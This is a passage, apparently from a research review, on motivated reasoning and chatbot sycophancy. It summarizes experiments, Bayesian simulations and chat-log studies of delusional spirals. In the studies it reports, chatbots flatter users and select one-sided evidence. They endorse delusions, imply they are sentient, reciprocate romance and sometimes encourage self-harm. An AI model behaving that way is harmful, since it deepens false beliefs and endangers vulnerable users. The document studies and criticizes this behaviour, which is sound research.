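She should also trust the study less. By the same arithmetic, her confidence that it is informative drops from 50% to 37.5%. A man who thought there was only a 10% chance that charges don't work would read the same study and become more confident that it is informative, going from 50% to about 58%. They agreed about the study's quality before they knew its result and now disagree, although neither has a stake in the answer.

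The woman may still have been guilty of motivated reasoning if she first doubted the study for reasons that suited her, but we can't tell from her change of mind whether she did.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, apply this argument to the two most common research designs. In one, everyone reads about a study with the same methods, but half are told that its conclusion suits their party and half that it doesn't. In the other, everyone reads the same information, attributed to one party or the other. People usually give higher ratings to the version that favors or comes from their own party, and researchers have taken this as a sign of motivated reasoning. However, changing the conclusion also changes how well the study fits participants' existing beliefs, and changing the party changes how reliable the source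 seems to them. Either could affect the ratings of someone who only wanted to be accurate.

The problem is older than that paper. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) traces it to at least 1993. It cites a 2019 discussion by James Druckman and Mary McGrath of "observational equivalence", meaning that the two explanations predict the same behaviour.

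### Experiments that pull wishes and beliefs apart

The best reply to the critics is to study situations in which people want one thing and expect another. The 2016 American election was one, since some Trump supporters expected Clinton to win. Tappin, one of the leading critics of the usual designs, told the psychology news site PsyPost about an earlier study in which he used this better design and found evidence of motivated reasoning. People changed their minds most when new polls favoured the candidate they wanted, while polls that matched what they expected had little extra effect.

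Little and Nunnari describe a neater test, which Michael Thaler published in 2024. Participants first estimate a figure by giving the number they think is as likely to be too high as too low. They then receive a message of unknown reliability that the true figure is higher, or that it is lower. Because they considered both equally likely, the message's direction gives them no reason to trust its source more or less. People nevertheless tend to trust the message more when it would move them towards what they want to believe.

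Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information. They relied on the fact that the order in which a rational person learns facts should not affect their final belief. In their first experiment, participants read about real ballot propositions and learned which party's politicians had endorsed them, either before or after reading reasons for or against. If party loyalty distorts how people read the reasons, an endorsement should matter more when it comes first. The experiment did not find this effect. In either order, an endorsement from their own party influenced participants more than twice as much as a reason in favour.

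In the second experiment, they gave no party information and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. The difference was nearly 12% among people who knew their side from the start. The extra effect came from people knowing, while reading, which conclusion they would have to defend.

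Motivated reasoning therefore seems to be real, but less common than often claimed. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, a 2025 article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, likewise concludes that earlier research does not justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable. Some people who appear loyal to a party may just be using its position as a shortcut because they know little about a policy. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, party endorsements influenced people less if they had read about the policy, but getting people to think harder made no difference by itself.

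So a transcript in which Devon asks for one side and dismisses the other would not show that his reasoning was driven by what he wanted to be true. It would help to know why he asked. If he wanted points to use in an argument with his neighbour, he was in much the same position as the people in Little and Nunnari's second experiment.

### How the question narrows the answer

Whatever Devon's motive, the wording of his request largely determined the response he would get. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 experiments with nearly 10,000 participants, in which people's existing beliefs influenced the search terms they chose. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for her is more likely to type "caffeine health risks" than "caffeine health effects". A search engine designed to return relevant pages then gives her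 pages about risks, and her belief persists. According to PsyPost's *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble*, this can happen even when people are not trying to confirm anything.

Neither a wish nor a flattering tool is necessary for this. It is enough that the tool answers the question as asked. Prompting people to allow for the narrowness of their own searches had limited success. Changing the tool worked better. When Leung and Urminsky built a search engine and a chatbot that returned broader results, people were more willing to revise their beliefs. (Researchers had been worried about this for some time. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had already studied how search systems built on language models affect the diversity of the information people look for.)

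A chatbot can also choose which evidence a person sees. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a version of Wason's task in which a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the new triplets. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. After seeing 2-4-6, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The chatbot then showed them another triplet, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all.

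For one group, the chatbot chose sequences that fit each participant's guess, so a person who said "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12. A second group got sequences that broke their guess, such as 2-8-14. A third group saw random even numbers regardless of their guess. For a fourth group, the chatbot had no instructions about how to choose.

Of the people who saw random numbers, 29.5% found the rule. With the uninstructed chatbot, 5.9% did, about the same as the 8.4% in the group whose examples the chatbot had deliberately fitted to their guesses. People's confidence rose by 5 points on average with the uninstructed chatbot and fell by 57 points with random numbers. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. The choice of examples probably did more than any flattery to keep people from finding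 the rule.

If confirming examples were the whole problem, examples chosen to disprove the guess should have helped a great deal. Only 14.1% of the people who got them found the rule, and the difference from the confirming group could be due to chance, which weakens the result. The confidence figure for random numbers is also less certain than it looks, because 16% of that group left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group.

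In Wason's original task, people chose the uninformative tests themselves, whereas here the chatbot chose them. Batista and Griffiths stress that the effect requires no motivated reasoning, because even a perfectly rational person will grow surer of a wrong guess if she mistakes the chatbot's examples for a fair sample. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses the same idea in its model of longer conversations.

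### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

People have more reason to be defensive when the subject is their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

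They then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it for eight rounds with a chatbot. Half used a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest used one that did not. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated themselves about one point more in the right than the second, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in an experiment where 804 people read an invented conflict and a single reply, perhaps because they had no memories of their own to set against the reply. The version that *Science* published in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusions.

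Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this willingness. Participants reported it after one conversation, so it doesn't show that anyone came to depend on a chatbot.

The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's point of view, so approval may not be the only cause of the damage. A man who is told he was right to miss his sister's wedding may also have gone through eight rounds of conversation without being asked how his sister felt.

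In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in politics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. The one-sided facts that the chatbot presented caused the change in attitudes, while its praise only made the conversation more enjoyable.

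Taking the praise out of a chatbot's replies would therefore leave much of the problem in place. Warning people may not help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers recruited 2,800 people to talk with a sycophantic chatbot about a personal dispute. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw the same warning with an explanation of the harm sycophancy can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them.

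### The evidence on the other side

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the largest challenge to this account. About 1,500 Americans each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest a sum of money or how much of it to give away. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes.

The chatbot was sycophantic by ordinary measures, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had decided alone. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread.) Talking to the chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected people to move further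 apart.

When the researchers made the chatbot even more sycophantic, people's views converged less, but they did not end up further apart than those of people who had used no chatbot. This is probably because even a biased adviser can be informative. If 62% of the considerations support the user, some of the 38% that do not will be new to her. In Batista and Griffiths's task, by contrast, an example chosen to fit the guess could not contradict it. How much a chatbot flatters may matter less than whether any part of its replies would have been different if the user were wrong.

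Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that users have learned to discount a chatbot's agreement. This is supported by their finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less. The warning-label experiment fits the suggestion poorly, because the sycophancy influenced people even though they knew about it. Perhaps people learn how much to discount through experience, and learn from a label only that they should. People may also discount flattery about an investment but not about a family quarrel.

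The choice of comparison also explains some of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with one that did not take the user's side. In the experiment with invented conflicts, the alternative reply told the user that he was in the wrong, so the difference between the groups could have come from the agreement, the criticism, or both. Rathje and colleagues tested ordinary models on four polarised political issues and, as Conlon and Schwardmann note, found no effect. Only chatbots that the researchers had made explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable sometimes shifted people's attitudes.

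Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) designed the longest trial with this problem in mind. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about their own lives over three weeks. The researchers picked topics in which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

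Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. They were also no less intellectually humble than the neutral group and no more inclined to think themselves better than average, so the study did not reproduce one of the effects that Rathje and colleagues had reported. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did.

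These results suggest that agreement adds little certainty by itself, and that much of what earlier experiments measured was the benefit of being challenged. The earlier results still matter for someone who would otherwise have talked to a blunt friend, because she loses that challenge by going to a chatbot. The comparison with a challenging chatbot is the right one for her, but not for someone who would otherwise have talked to nobody.

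The trial did find effects on relationships. After three weeks, the sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). It also had a weaker preference for taking personal problems to friends and family rather than the chatbot. Friends and family would often notice a false belief developing. A sycophantic chatbot could therefore weaken a person's protection against false beliefs without making her surer of any particular one, though three weeks is too short to see whether that happens.

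The trial also differed from Paul's case in that no single idea could build up over weeks of shared history. The chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations, and participants discussed a range of topics.

### Whether people want to be agreed with

If people mostly used chatbots to protect their beliefs, they should prefer the ones that agree most. The evidence is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and then choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like the amount of agreement that current models provide without wanting more, or they may want agreement about personal troubles but information about money.

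People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. Their choice seems to reflect a wish for company more than a directional goal. A person can go back to an agreeable chatbot every evening without caring much whether it is right, and still hear the same one-sided account each time.

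### What an agreeable tool changes

Kunda's limit depends on how hard it is to build a convincing case. Before chatbots, Devon would have needed to find a sympathetic newspaper or campaign group, and he might have come across an objection while looking. A chatbot can now give him ten reasons in a few seconds. As Batista and Griffiths point out, a search engine filters pages that already exist, while a language model writes new text on demand. The difference matters most for unusual ideas. Someone who searches for support for a theory that nobody has defended will find very little, which should make her wonder whether the theory is sound. A chatbot can write the first defence of it, in fluent prose, so she no longer gets that warning.

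The chatbot can also serve as the dispassionate observer. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. So a user may get her case from a chatbot, ask the same chatbot whether the case is sound, and count the answer as an independent opinion. If this happens often, people will be able to justify to themselves conclusions they would once have had to give up. None of these experiments tested that directly, because they measured how sure people were, not what they could persuade themselves of.

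Devon is still a long way from a delusion. He feels he owes people reasons and would be embarrassed to have none. If his neighbour refuted all ten, he might look for an eleventh, but on Kunda's account he would eventually run out and have to concede something. People with delusions also offer reasons, but their certainty doesn't depend on them. The jealous husband cites the coats in his hall, and Paul can explain why the manufacturer would deny that its program is conscious.

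Devon's neighbours dislike the road charge too. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research programme on how group values influence beliefs about public policy, links politically motivated reasoning to the groups that people actually belong to, whose members tend to share values with political significance. Devon might lose some of his neighbours' goodwill if he changed his mind, so he has a reason unrelated to traffic to keep his belief. But his neighbours also limit how extreme that belief becomes, because they would object if he told them that the charge was a plot against him personally. Paul has no such group that shares his belief, and it has set him against his sister.

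Wishes also don't explain delusions very well in general. Many delusions are persecutory, and it is much harder to see why someone would want to be the target of a conspiracy than the chosen messenger of a conscious machine.

The distinction is least clear for a person who wants something to be true but has no group that shares the belief. He still feels he must justify it, so he takes it to a chatbot, which accepts his justification. He has met the standard Kunda describes, though no other person has heard his argument.

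## How user and chatbot can strengthen a false belief together

Suppose this man goes back to the chatbot the next evening and starts from the argument it accepted the night before. The chatbot now continues from a longer record of agreement, and its replies sound convinced. After some weeks, he may hold a belief that he never set out to defend and that nobody told the chatbot to promote. Psychiatrists knew of something similar between two people long before chatbots existed.

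### A delusion shared by two people

In 1877 the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described *folie à deux*, or "madness of two". Nielsen and Osler explain that in the classic form, a person with a psychotic illness (the inducer) passes a delusion on to someone close to them who is not psychotic. The ICD-10 called this induced delusional disorder, but neither the ICD-11 nor the DSM-5 lists it as a separate diagnosis.

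*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chatbot and its user can fall into a similar pattern. For example, a man suspects that his colleagues deliberately left him out of a lunch, and the chatbot replies that it does sound deliberate. He becomes surer and mentions two other slights, and the chatbot's next reply treats deliberate exclusion as better established. The paper calls this process *bidirectional belief amplification*. Two of the researchers work in British mental health clinics and report similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

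Nielsen and Osler object that the comparison treats the machine as the inducer, and a machine can't be psychotic. They add that Lasègue and Falret saw "insanity" in the inducer and only "absurdity" in the other person, whereas some of these users are seriously ill themselves. These objections are right about diagnosis, but they are weaker against the proposed loop, which requires only that each side's messages affect the other's. Dohnány and colleagues use a chatbot's "belief" as shorthand for its capacity to play a character who has beliefs. Lipinska and Brosnahan (2025), in *The Ontological Dissonance Hypothesis*, also base the comparison on the dynamics of the relationship.

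The old diagnosis raises a useful question about who induces whom. According to the ICD-10, the induced person's delusions usually disappear once the pair separate, while the inducer stays ill. If a chatbot gave a healthy user the idea, removing the chatbot should help a great deal. If the user already had the idea and the chatbot restated it in better prose, removing the chatbot would end the encouragement but not the illness.

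To test for a loop, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini talk to each other in 300 short conversations about the missed lunch. One copy played users with different degrees of paranoia, and the other played chatbots that ranged from inquisitive to paranoid. A third copy rated how paranoid each message was. Paranoia in a chatbot's message predicted paranoia in the user's next one (coefficient 0.37), and the reverse effect was slightly larger (0.45). But a model playing a paranoid user continues a paranoid text for the same reason the chatbot does, so the simulation is evidence about the chatbot, not the human user. Dohnány and colleagues also say that it can reveal little about human thinking.

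### A simulated user who reasons perfectly

People with no mental illness might also be caught in such a loop. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a user who never makes an error in weighing evidence. She is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the simulation they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

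1. The user voices one of the two views. She picks it at random in proportion to her credence, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot draws two facts that bear on the question, such as a study that found no link with autism and a report of a severe allergic reaction.
3. The chatbot mentions one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic one gives whichever reply most supports the view she has just voiced, and makes something up if neither fact will do.
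4. The user updates her credence by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that she has heard a randomly chosen true fact.

Each fact has a 60% chance of favouring the truth and a 40% chance of favouring the false view. A fact is therefore 1.5 times as likely to appear if the side it favours is right, so hearing it multiplies the odds on that side by 1.5.

A chatbot that invents evidence could convince the user of anything. A sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts can still choose which of the two facts it has drawn to report. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot lacks a supporting fact only when both facts favour safety, which happens in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of rounds. In the other 64%, it can report a true fact that supports her claim.

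| Chatbot | Chance that the reply supports the false view, if she has just voiced it | The same chance, if she has just voiced the true view |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Sycophant limited to true facts | 64% | 16% |
| Sycophant free to invent | 100% | 0% |

Suppose she starts at even odds and voices the false view every time. To be 99% sure of it, she needs odds of 99 to 1, which takes twelve more supporting facts than opposing ones. Eleven would bring her to about 86 to 1, and twelve to about 130 to 1. Over 100 rounds, the truthful sycophant would give her 64 supporting facts and 36 opposing ones on average. At that rate she gets twelve ahead in about 43 rounds, or one long evening, without hearing anything false. An impartial chatbot would give her 20 more opposing facts than supporting ones per 100 rounds on average, and her chance of ever getting twelve ahead would be below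 1%.

In the actual simulation, she does not voice the false view every time. At even odds she voices the true view in half the rounds, and the sycophant then finds true support for it 84% of the time. As a result, the sycophant at that point moves her towards the truth as fast as an impartial chatbot would. Once her credence in the false view passes about 71%, she voices it so often that the chatbot's choices push her further from the truth on average. She can reach that level from even odds with a lead of only three facts supporting the false view, so a short run of bad luck early on can decide the outcome. If the chatbot is sycophantic in every round and the conversation has no time limit, her chance of eventually reaching 99% credence in the false view is about 15%. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models a similar process with more elaborate equations, in which a user's opinion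 can settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional.

Real people don't weigh evidence so exactly. Dohnány and colleagues cite research in which people with psychosis tended to form confident beliefs on very little evidence. If the user treated every fact as favouring its side by 3 to 1, she would need a lead of only five facts instead of twelve. If she voiced the false view each time, she would reach that lead in about 18 rounds. So a person who jumps to conclusions would be at greater risk from the same chatbot.

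### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at eleven levels of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never flatters to one that flatters in every reply. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false view.

With the impartial chatbot this almost never happened. With a sycophant that could invent evidence, it happened more often at every level, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was, half the users ended up sure of the false view and the rest sure of the true one, because the replies no longer contained any information about vaccines. Limiting the sycophant to true facts lowered the rate of spirals, but the rate still rose with sycophancy. (Chandra and colleagues cite a study that put sycophancy in leading models at 50% to 70% of replies.)

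They also tested a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused some spirals too, but fewer than the sycophant did at every level. This comparison is the best support for their view that agreement does harm beyond that of false information. A sycophant's claims add up because they follow the user's opinion, while random false claims may push her in different directions. The experiment by Batista and Griffiths suggests that people respond similarly, since participants stayed confident in wrong guesses when a chatbot picked true examples that fitted those guesses.

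### Users who know about the flattery

Suspecting a chatbot of sycophancy does not always stop the spiral, although a user who knew that it was flattering her could discount what it told her. Chandra and colleagues point to two well-known cases in which transcripts show that the user came to suspect sycophancy and kept spiralling. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

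A fully informed user, who knows that the chatbot always picks a true fact that agrees with her if it can, should discount the supporting facts it gives her. It would find one 84% of the time if she were right and 64% of the time if she were wrong, so a supporting fact now favours her view by only about 1.3 to 1. An opposing fact counts for more than before, 2.25 to 1 against her, because the chatbot mentions one only when it can't find a supporting fact. Over ten typical rounds of voicing the false view, a naive user would go from 50% to about 76% sure of it, while an informed user would drop from 50% to about 24%.

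The informed user in the simulations knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She starts out thinking every level of sycophancy equally likely and has to learn both the level and the truth about vaccines from the same replies. She spirals much less often than the naive user, but she still sometimes does. When the chatbot could invent evidence, the rate of spirals was clearly higher than with an impartial chatbot for sycophancy levels between 10% and 50%. The rate then declined, because a chatbot that flatters most of the time is easier to detect. When the chatbot had to be truthful, the rate was clearly higher at levels of 20% and above. The truthful sycophant was more effective against an informed user than the one that could invent evidence, probably because she finds it harder to notice a biased selection of facts than repeated inventions.

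Chandra and colleagues compare this to *Bayesian persuasion*, a result that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. Imagine that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty and that a judge convicts anyone she thinks is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. With no further evidence, she would convict nobody. The prosecutor can choose what kind of investigation to run but must report its result honestly. He picks one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, and she convicts 60 of the 100 defendants.

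A sender can therefore still influence someone who fully knows the sender's strategy, but the comparison also shows that this influence is limited. The judge is right about the odds in every case, and the prosecutor exploits her rule for acting on them. The informed chatbot user has a similar protection. If her assumptions about the chatbot are correct and she starts at even odds, she can become 99% sure of something false in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The naive user's risk is much higher because she wrongly assumes that the chatbot picks its facts at random. Both users are ideal Bayesians, but that mistake accounts for most of the danger in the simulations.

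The prosecutor wants a conviction every time, just as the campaign group wanted Marta to support the road charge. The simulated chatbot, by contrast, has no position to argue for and would have agreed just as readily that vaccines are safe. It therefore does not persuade in the narrow sense, and the user can become falsely certain without wanting either answer to be true.

### Whether the simulated user is deluded

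At 99%, the simulated user is about as sure as Paul, but she would become less sure if she heard from someone else. An impartial chatbot would bring her back to even odds in about 60 rounds, and a single piece of evidence that favoured safety by 100 to 1 would do so immediately.

Learning how the chatbot had chosen its facts would affect her even more. Suppose she voiced the false view for 44 rounds and heard 28 supporting facts and 16 opposing ones, which left her more than 99% sure of it. A friend then shows her that the chatbot had been picking whatever agreed with her. If she believes the friend and reweighs the same 44 facts, her confidence in the false view falls to about 0.5%. Paul's sister gave him similar information, but it didn't change his mind.

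The simulation therefore explains how someone can become certain of something false, but not why the certainty survives correction. A user who is already 99% sure has some reason to distrust anyone who disagrees, as the road-charge example showed for a study with an unwelcome result. If she came to trust only the chatbot, she might look incorrigible to her family. But Chandra and colleagues included no other sources, so their results can't show whether this would happen. They also left out the sleeplessness and withdrawal that often accompany these episodes. Their "catastrophic delusional spiral" ends in a strong false belief, which may or may not be a delusion.

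### What the chat logs contain

Simulations can only show that a loop is possible, so researchers have searched the chat logs of people who say that chatbots harmed them for evidence that one occurs. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 such users, some of them through the Human Line Project, for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the files recorded the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

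The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots did, such as claiming that the chatbot was sentient. They then had a Google language model mark which codes applied to each message.

| What the message did | Average share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot praised or encouraged the user | 65% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot brought in mystical themes such as awakening | 42% |
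| Chatbot gave the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29% |
| Chatbot implied that it was sentient | 21% |
| User implied that the chatbot was sentient | 21% of user messages |
| User expressed a delusion | 15.5% |

The chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users expressed them. This suggests that the chatbots did more than repeat users' beliefs, although chatbot replies also tend to be longer, which leaves more room for a delusional sentence.

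Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Moore and colleagues checked the automatic coding against the majority view of three human raters, using 20 messages for each code. The raters confirmed 13 of the 14 messages the program had marked as a chatbot implying sentience. They confirmed only 4 of the 13 it had marked for grand significance, so the 37.5% figure is probably much too high. For delusions, they confirmed 9 of 12 chatbot messages and 8 of 12 user messages.

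Many of the conversations kept returning to the relationship between user and chatbot. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same point. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which they did in 69 messages, the chatbots discouraged it a little over half the time and encouraged or assisted it about 10% of the time. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

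In the summarized logs, the false idea could come from either the user or the chatbot. One user believed they had invented a way to see into the future, based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics. Another asked for mind-blowing insights and received "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed further. But a user who came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs seems to have brought much of the anger to the conversation. In one log, the user did what Paul's sister had done and offered articles and other people's accounts as evidence against the chatbot's sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that the discovery had put them in danger.

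Several logs started as fiction. One user was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and fell in love with it after it wrote love letters. Neither the user nor the chatbot needs to assert anything false at the start. They build up a story together, and at some point the user stops treating it as fiction. This process is hard to describe as persuasion or as a search for agreement with an existing belief.

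### Which speaker influences which

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people to estimate how much user and chatbot influenced each other. They classified each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then used a statistical model to predict each classification from earlier ones. The model included four pathways: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each speaker's earlier messages to their later ones.

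Each delusional message influences later messages along its pathways, and this influence fades from turn to turn. The *coefficient* measures the influence before any fading. The *half-life* is the number of turns it takes for the influence to fall by half. Because some fading happens before the next message, the third column below, which is derived from the first two, is easier to interpret than the coefficients.

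| Pathway | Coefficient | Half-life in turns | Effect of one delusional message on the odds that the next message is delusional |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | multiplied by 3.5 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | multiplied by 1.7 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | multiplied by 2.6 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | multiplied by 2.1 |

When neither side had recently sent a delusional message, a typical user in the sample had about a 5% chance of sending one next. One delusional reply from the chatbot raised that chance to about 8%. One delusional message from the user raised the chance of a delusional reply from about 7% to 21%. The user's influence on the chatbot was stronger at first, but it faded so fast that the chatbot's influence on the user was larger after about two more turns.

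The chatbot's influence on itself mattered most because it fades slowly and accumulates. The estimates imply that after a long run of delusional replies, the next reply has about an 81% chance of being delusional, even if the user has said nothing delusional for some time. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user starts it.

If this is right, a company could train its chatbot to agree less with users and still leave it too influenced by its own earlier replies. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so it would drop the false view as soon as the user did. The chatbots in the logs appear to have kept supporting false beliefs partly because of what they had already written. Mehta and colleagues therefore want developers to test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether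 it avoids giving one.

To check whether the chatbots influenced the users, the researchers fitted a second version of the model without the pathway from chatbot to user. The full version predicted the messages better, and a *likelihood-ratio test*, which measures the improvement, gave a statistic of 2,988. With three extra parameters, chance alone would produce a value above about 11 only once in a hundred times, so it is not a plausible explanation. But the statistic is so large partly because there were about 181,000 user messages to predict, enough for even a modest dependence to show up clearly. The test also can't identify where the dependence comes from.

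### Whether the chatbot's influence is real

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this is evidence of Granger causality. One series of events *Granger-causes* another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. A falling barometer Granger-causes storms, but holding the needle still wouldn't prevent a storm, because both depend on air pressure.

In the chat logs, an untreated illness could shape both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. Suppose a man is becoming manic and sleeps less each night. He writes more and more about his mission, and the chatbot replies in kind. His illness affects both his next message and the messages that prompted the chatbot's last reply. The statistical model accounts for his recent messages, but only by whether each one counts as delusional, which is a poor measure of how ill he is. The chatbot's replies may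 then help predict his next message because they reflect his condition, even if they don't affect him. A change of subject could have a similar effect, since both his messages and the chatbot's will tend to count as delusional while they discuss his mission and not while they discuss dinner.

Labeling errors can also make it seem that the chatbot introduced a delusion when the user did. The automatic coding missed about one in five of the user messages that human raters marked as endorsing a delusion. If a user hints that a number keeps appearing to her, the program may miss the hint. If the chatbot then replies that the universe is calling her and she agrees, the labels will show the chatbot expressing the delusion first, although she introduced the idea.

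A more specific problem is that the program read each message together with the three before it when assigning labels. If a user writes "Yes, exactly, what do we do first?", nobody can tell whether this endorses a delusion without looking at the chatbot's last reply. The program therefore needed the earlier messages, and its instructions were to use them only to settle the meaning of the message it was labeling. But the chatbot's reply still helps determine the user's label as well as its own, so the two labels could be correlated even if the reply had no effect on what the user believed.

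The half-lives give some idea of how much this could matter. When the speakers take turns, the three messages before each user message include the chatbot's last two replies. According to the estimates, about 82% of a reply's total influence on the user falls on the next two user messages, which the program labelled with that reply in view. The estimated influence of the chatbot on the user, which the likelihood-ratio test was meant to establish, is therefore highly vulnerable to this problem. The chatbot's estimated influence on itself is less vulnerable, because only about a quarter of it falls on a reply that the program labelled with the earlier one in view, though it could still reflect a conversation that stays on one subject. Agreement with the human raters doesn't rule out the problem, because they saw the same three messages. A better check would be to label a sample of messages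 with the context hidden, or replaced with context from another conversation, and see how far the coefficients fall.

The way users were selected also limits the conclusions. As with the Human Line reports, the logs came from people who believed that a chatbot had done harm, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. If heavy users who stayed well received just as much praise and as many claims of sentience, those replies would look less dangerous. The samples also contain few or no cases in which someone brought a delusional idea to a chatbot and lost interest after it steadily disagreed.

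Disagreement may not have helped, either. Mehta and colleagues cite clinical work in which flatly contradicting a delusion often failed. They measured what happened after a chatbot endorsed a delusion, but not what happened after it objected. So even if endorsement has a causal effect, their findings don't show whether contradicting the user, changing the subject or suggesting sleep would help more.

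Researchers could make better comparisons without trying to induce delusions in anyone. Companies sometimes move every user to a new model on a date the users did not choose. If people's messages became less delusional soon after a move to a less sycophantic model, while the subject and their hours of use stayed the same, it would be hard to attribute the change to their illness. Moore and colleagues had some messages from GPT-5 as well as GPT-4o, but too few to draw conclusions about the difference.

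*DelusionEval* (2026) gave other chatbots the conversation histories of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, then compared the new replies with the originals. This can show whether a different chatbot would have answered differently at the same point, but not what the user would have written back.

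## Telling the three apart in hard cases

A chat log often doesn't show which of the three processes a person is going through. Marta, Devon and Paul each got reasons for a belief from a chatbot, and a few pages from one person's log could look much like a few pages from another's. The three processes differ mostly in where the belief came from and what happens to it outside the chat.

### Six questions to ask about a belief

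Six questions for telling the three apart can be inferred from research on persuasion, motivated reasoning and delusions. Nobody has validated them as a test or checked whether two people using them would reach the same answer.

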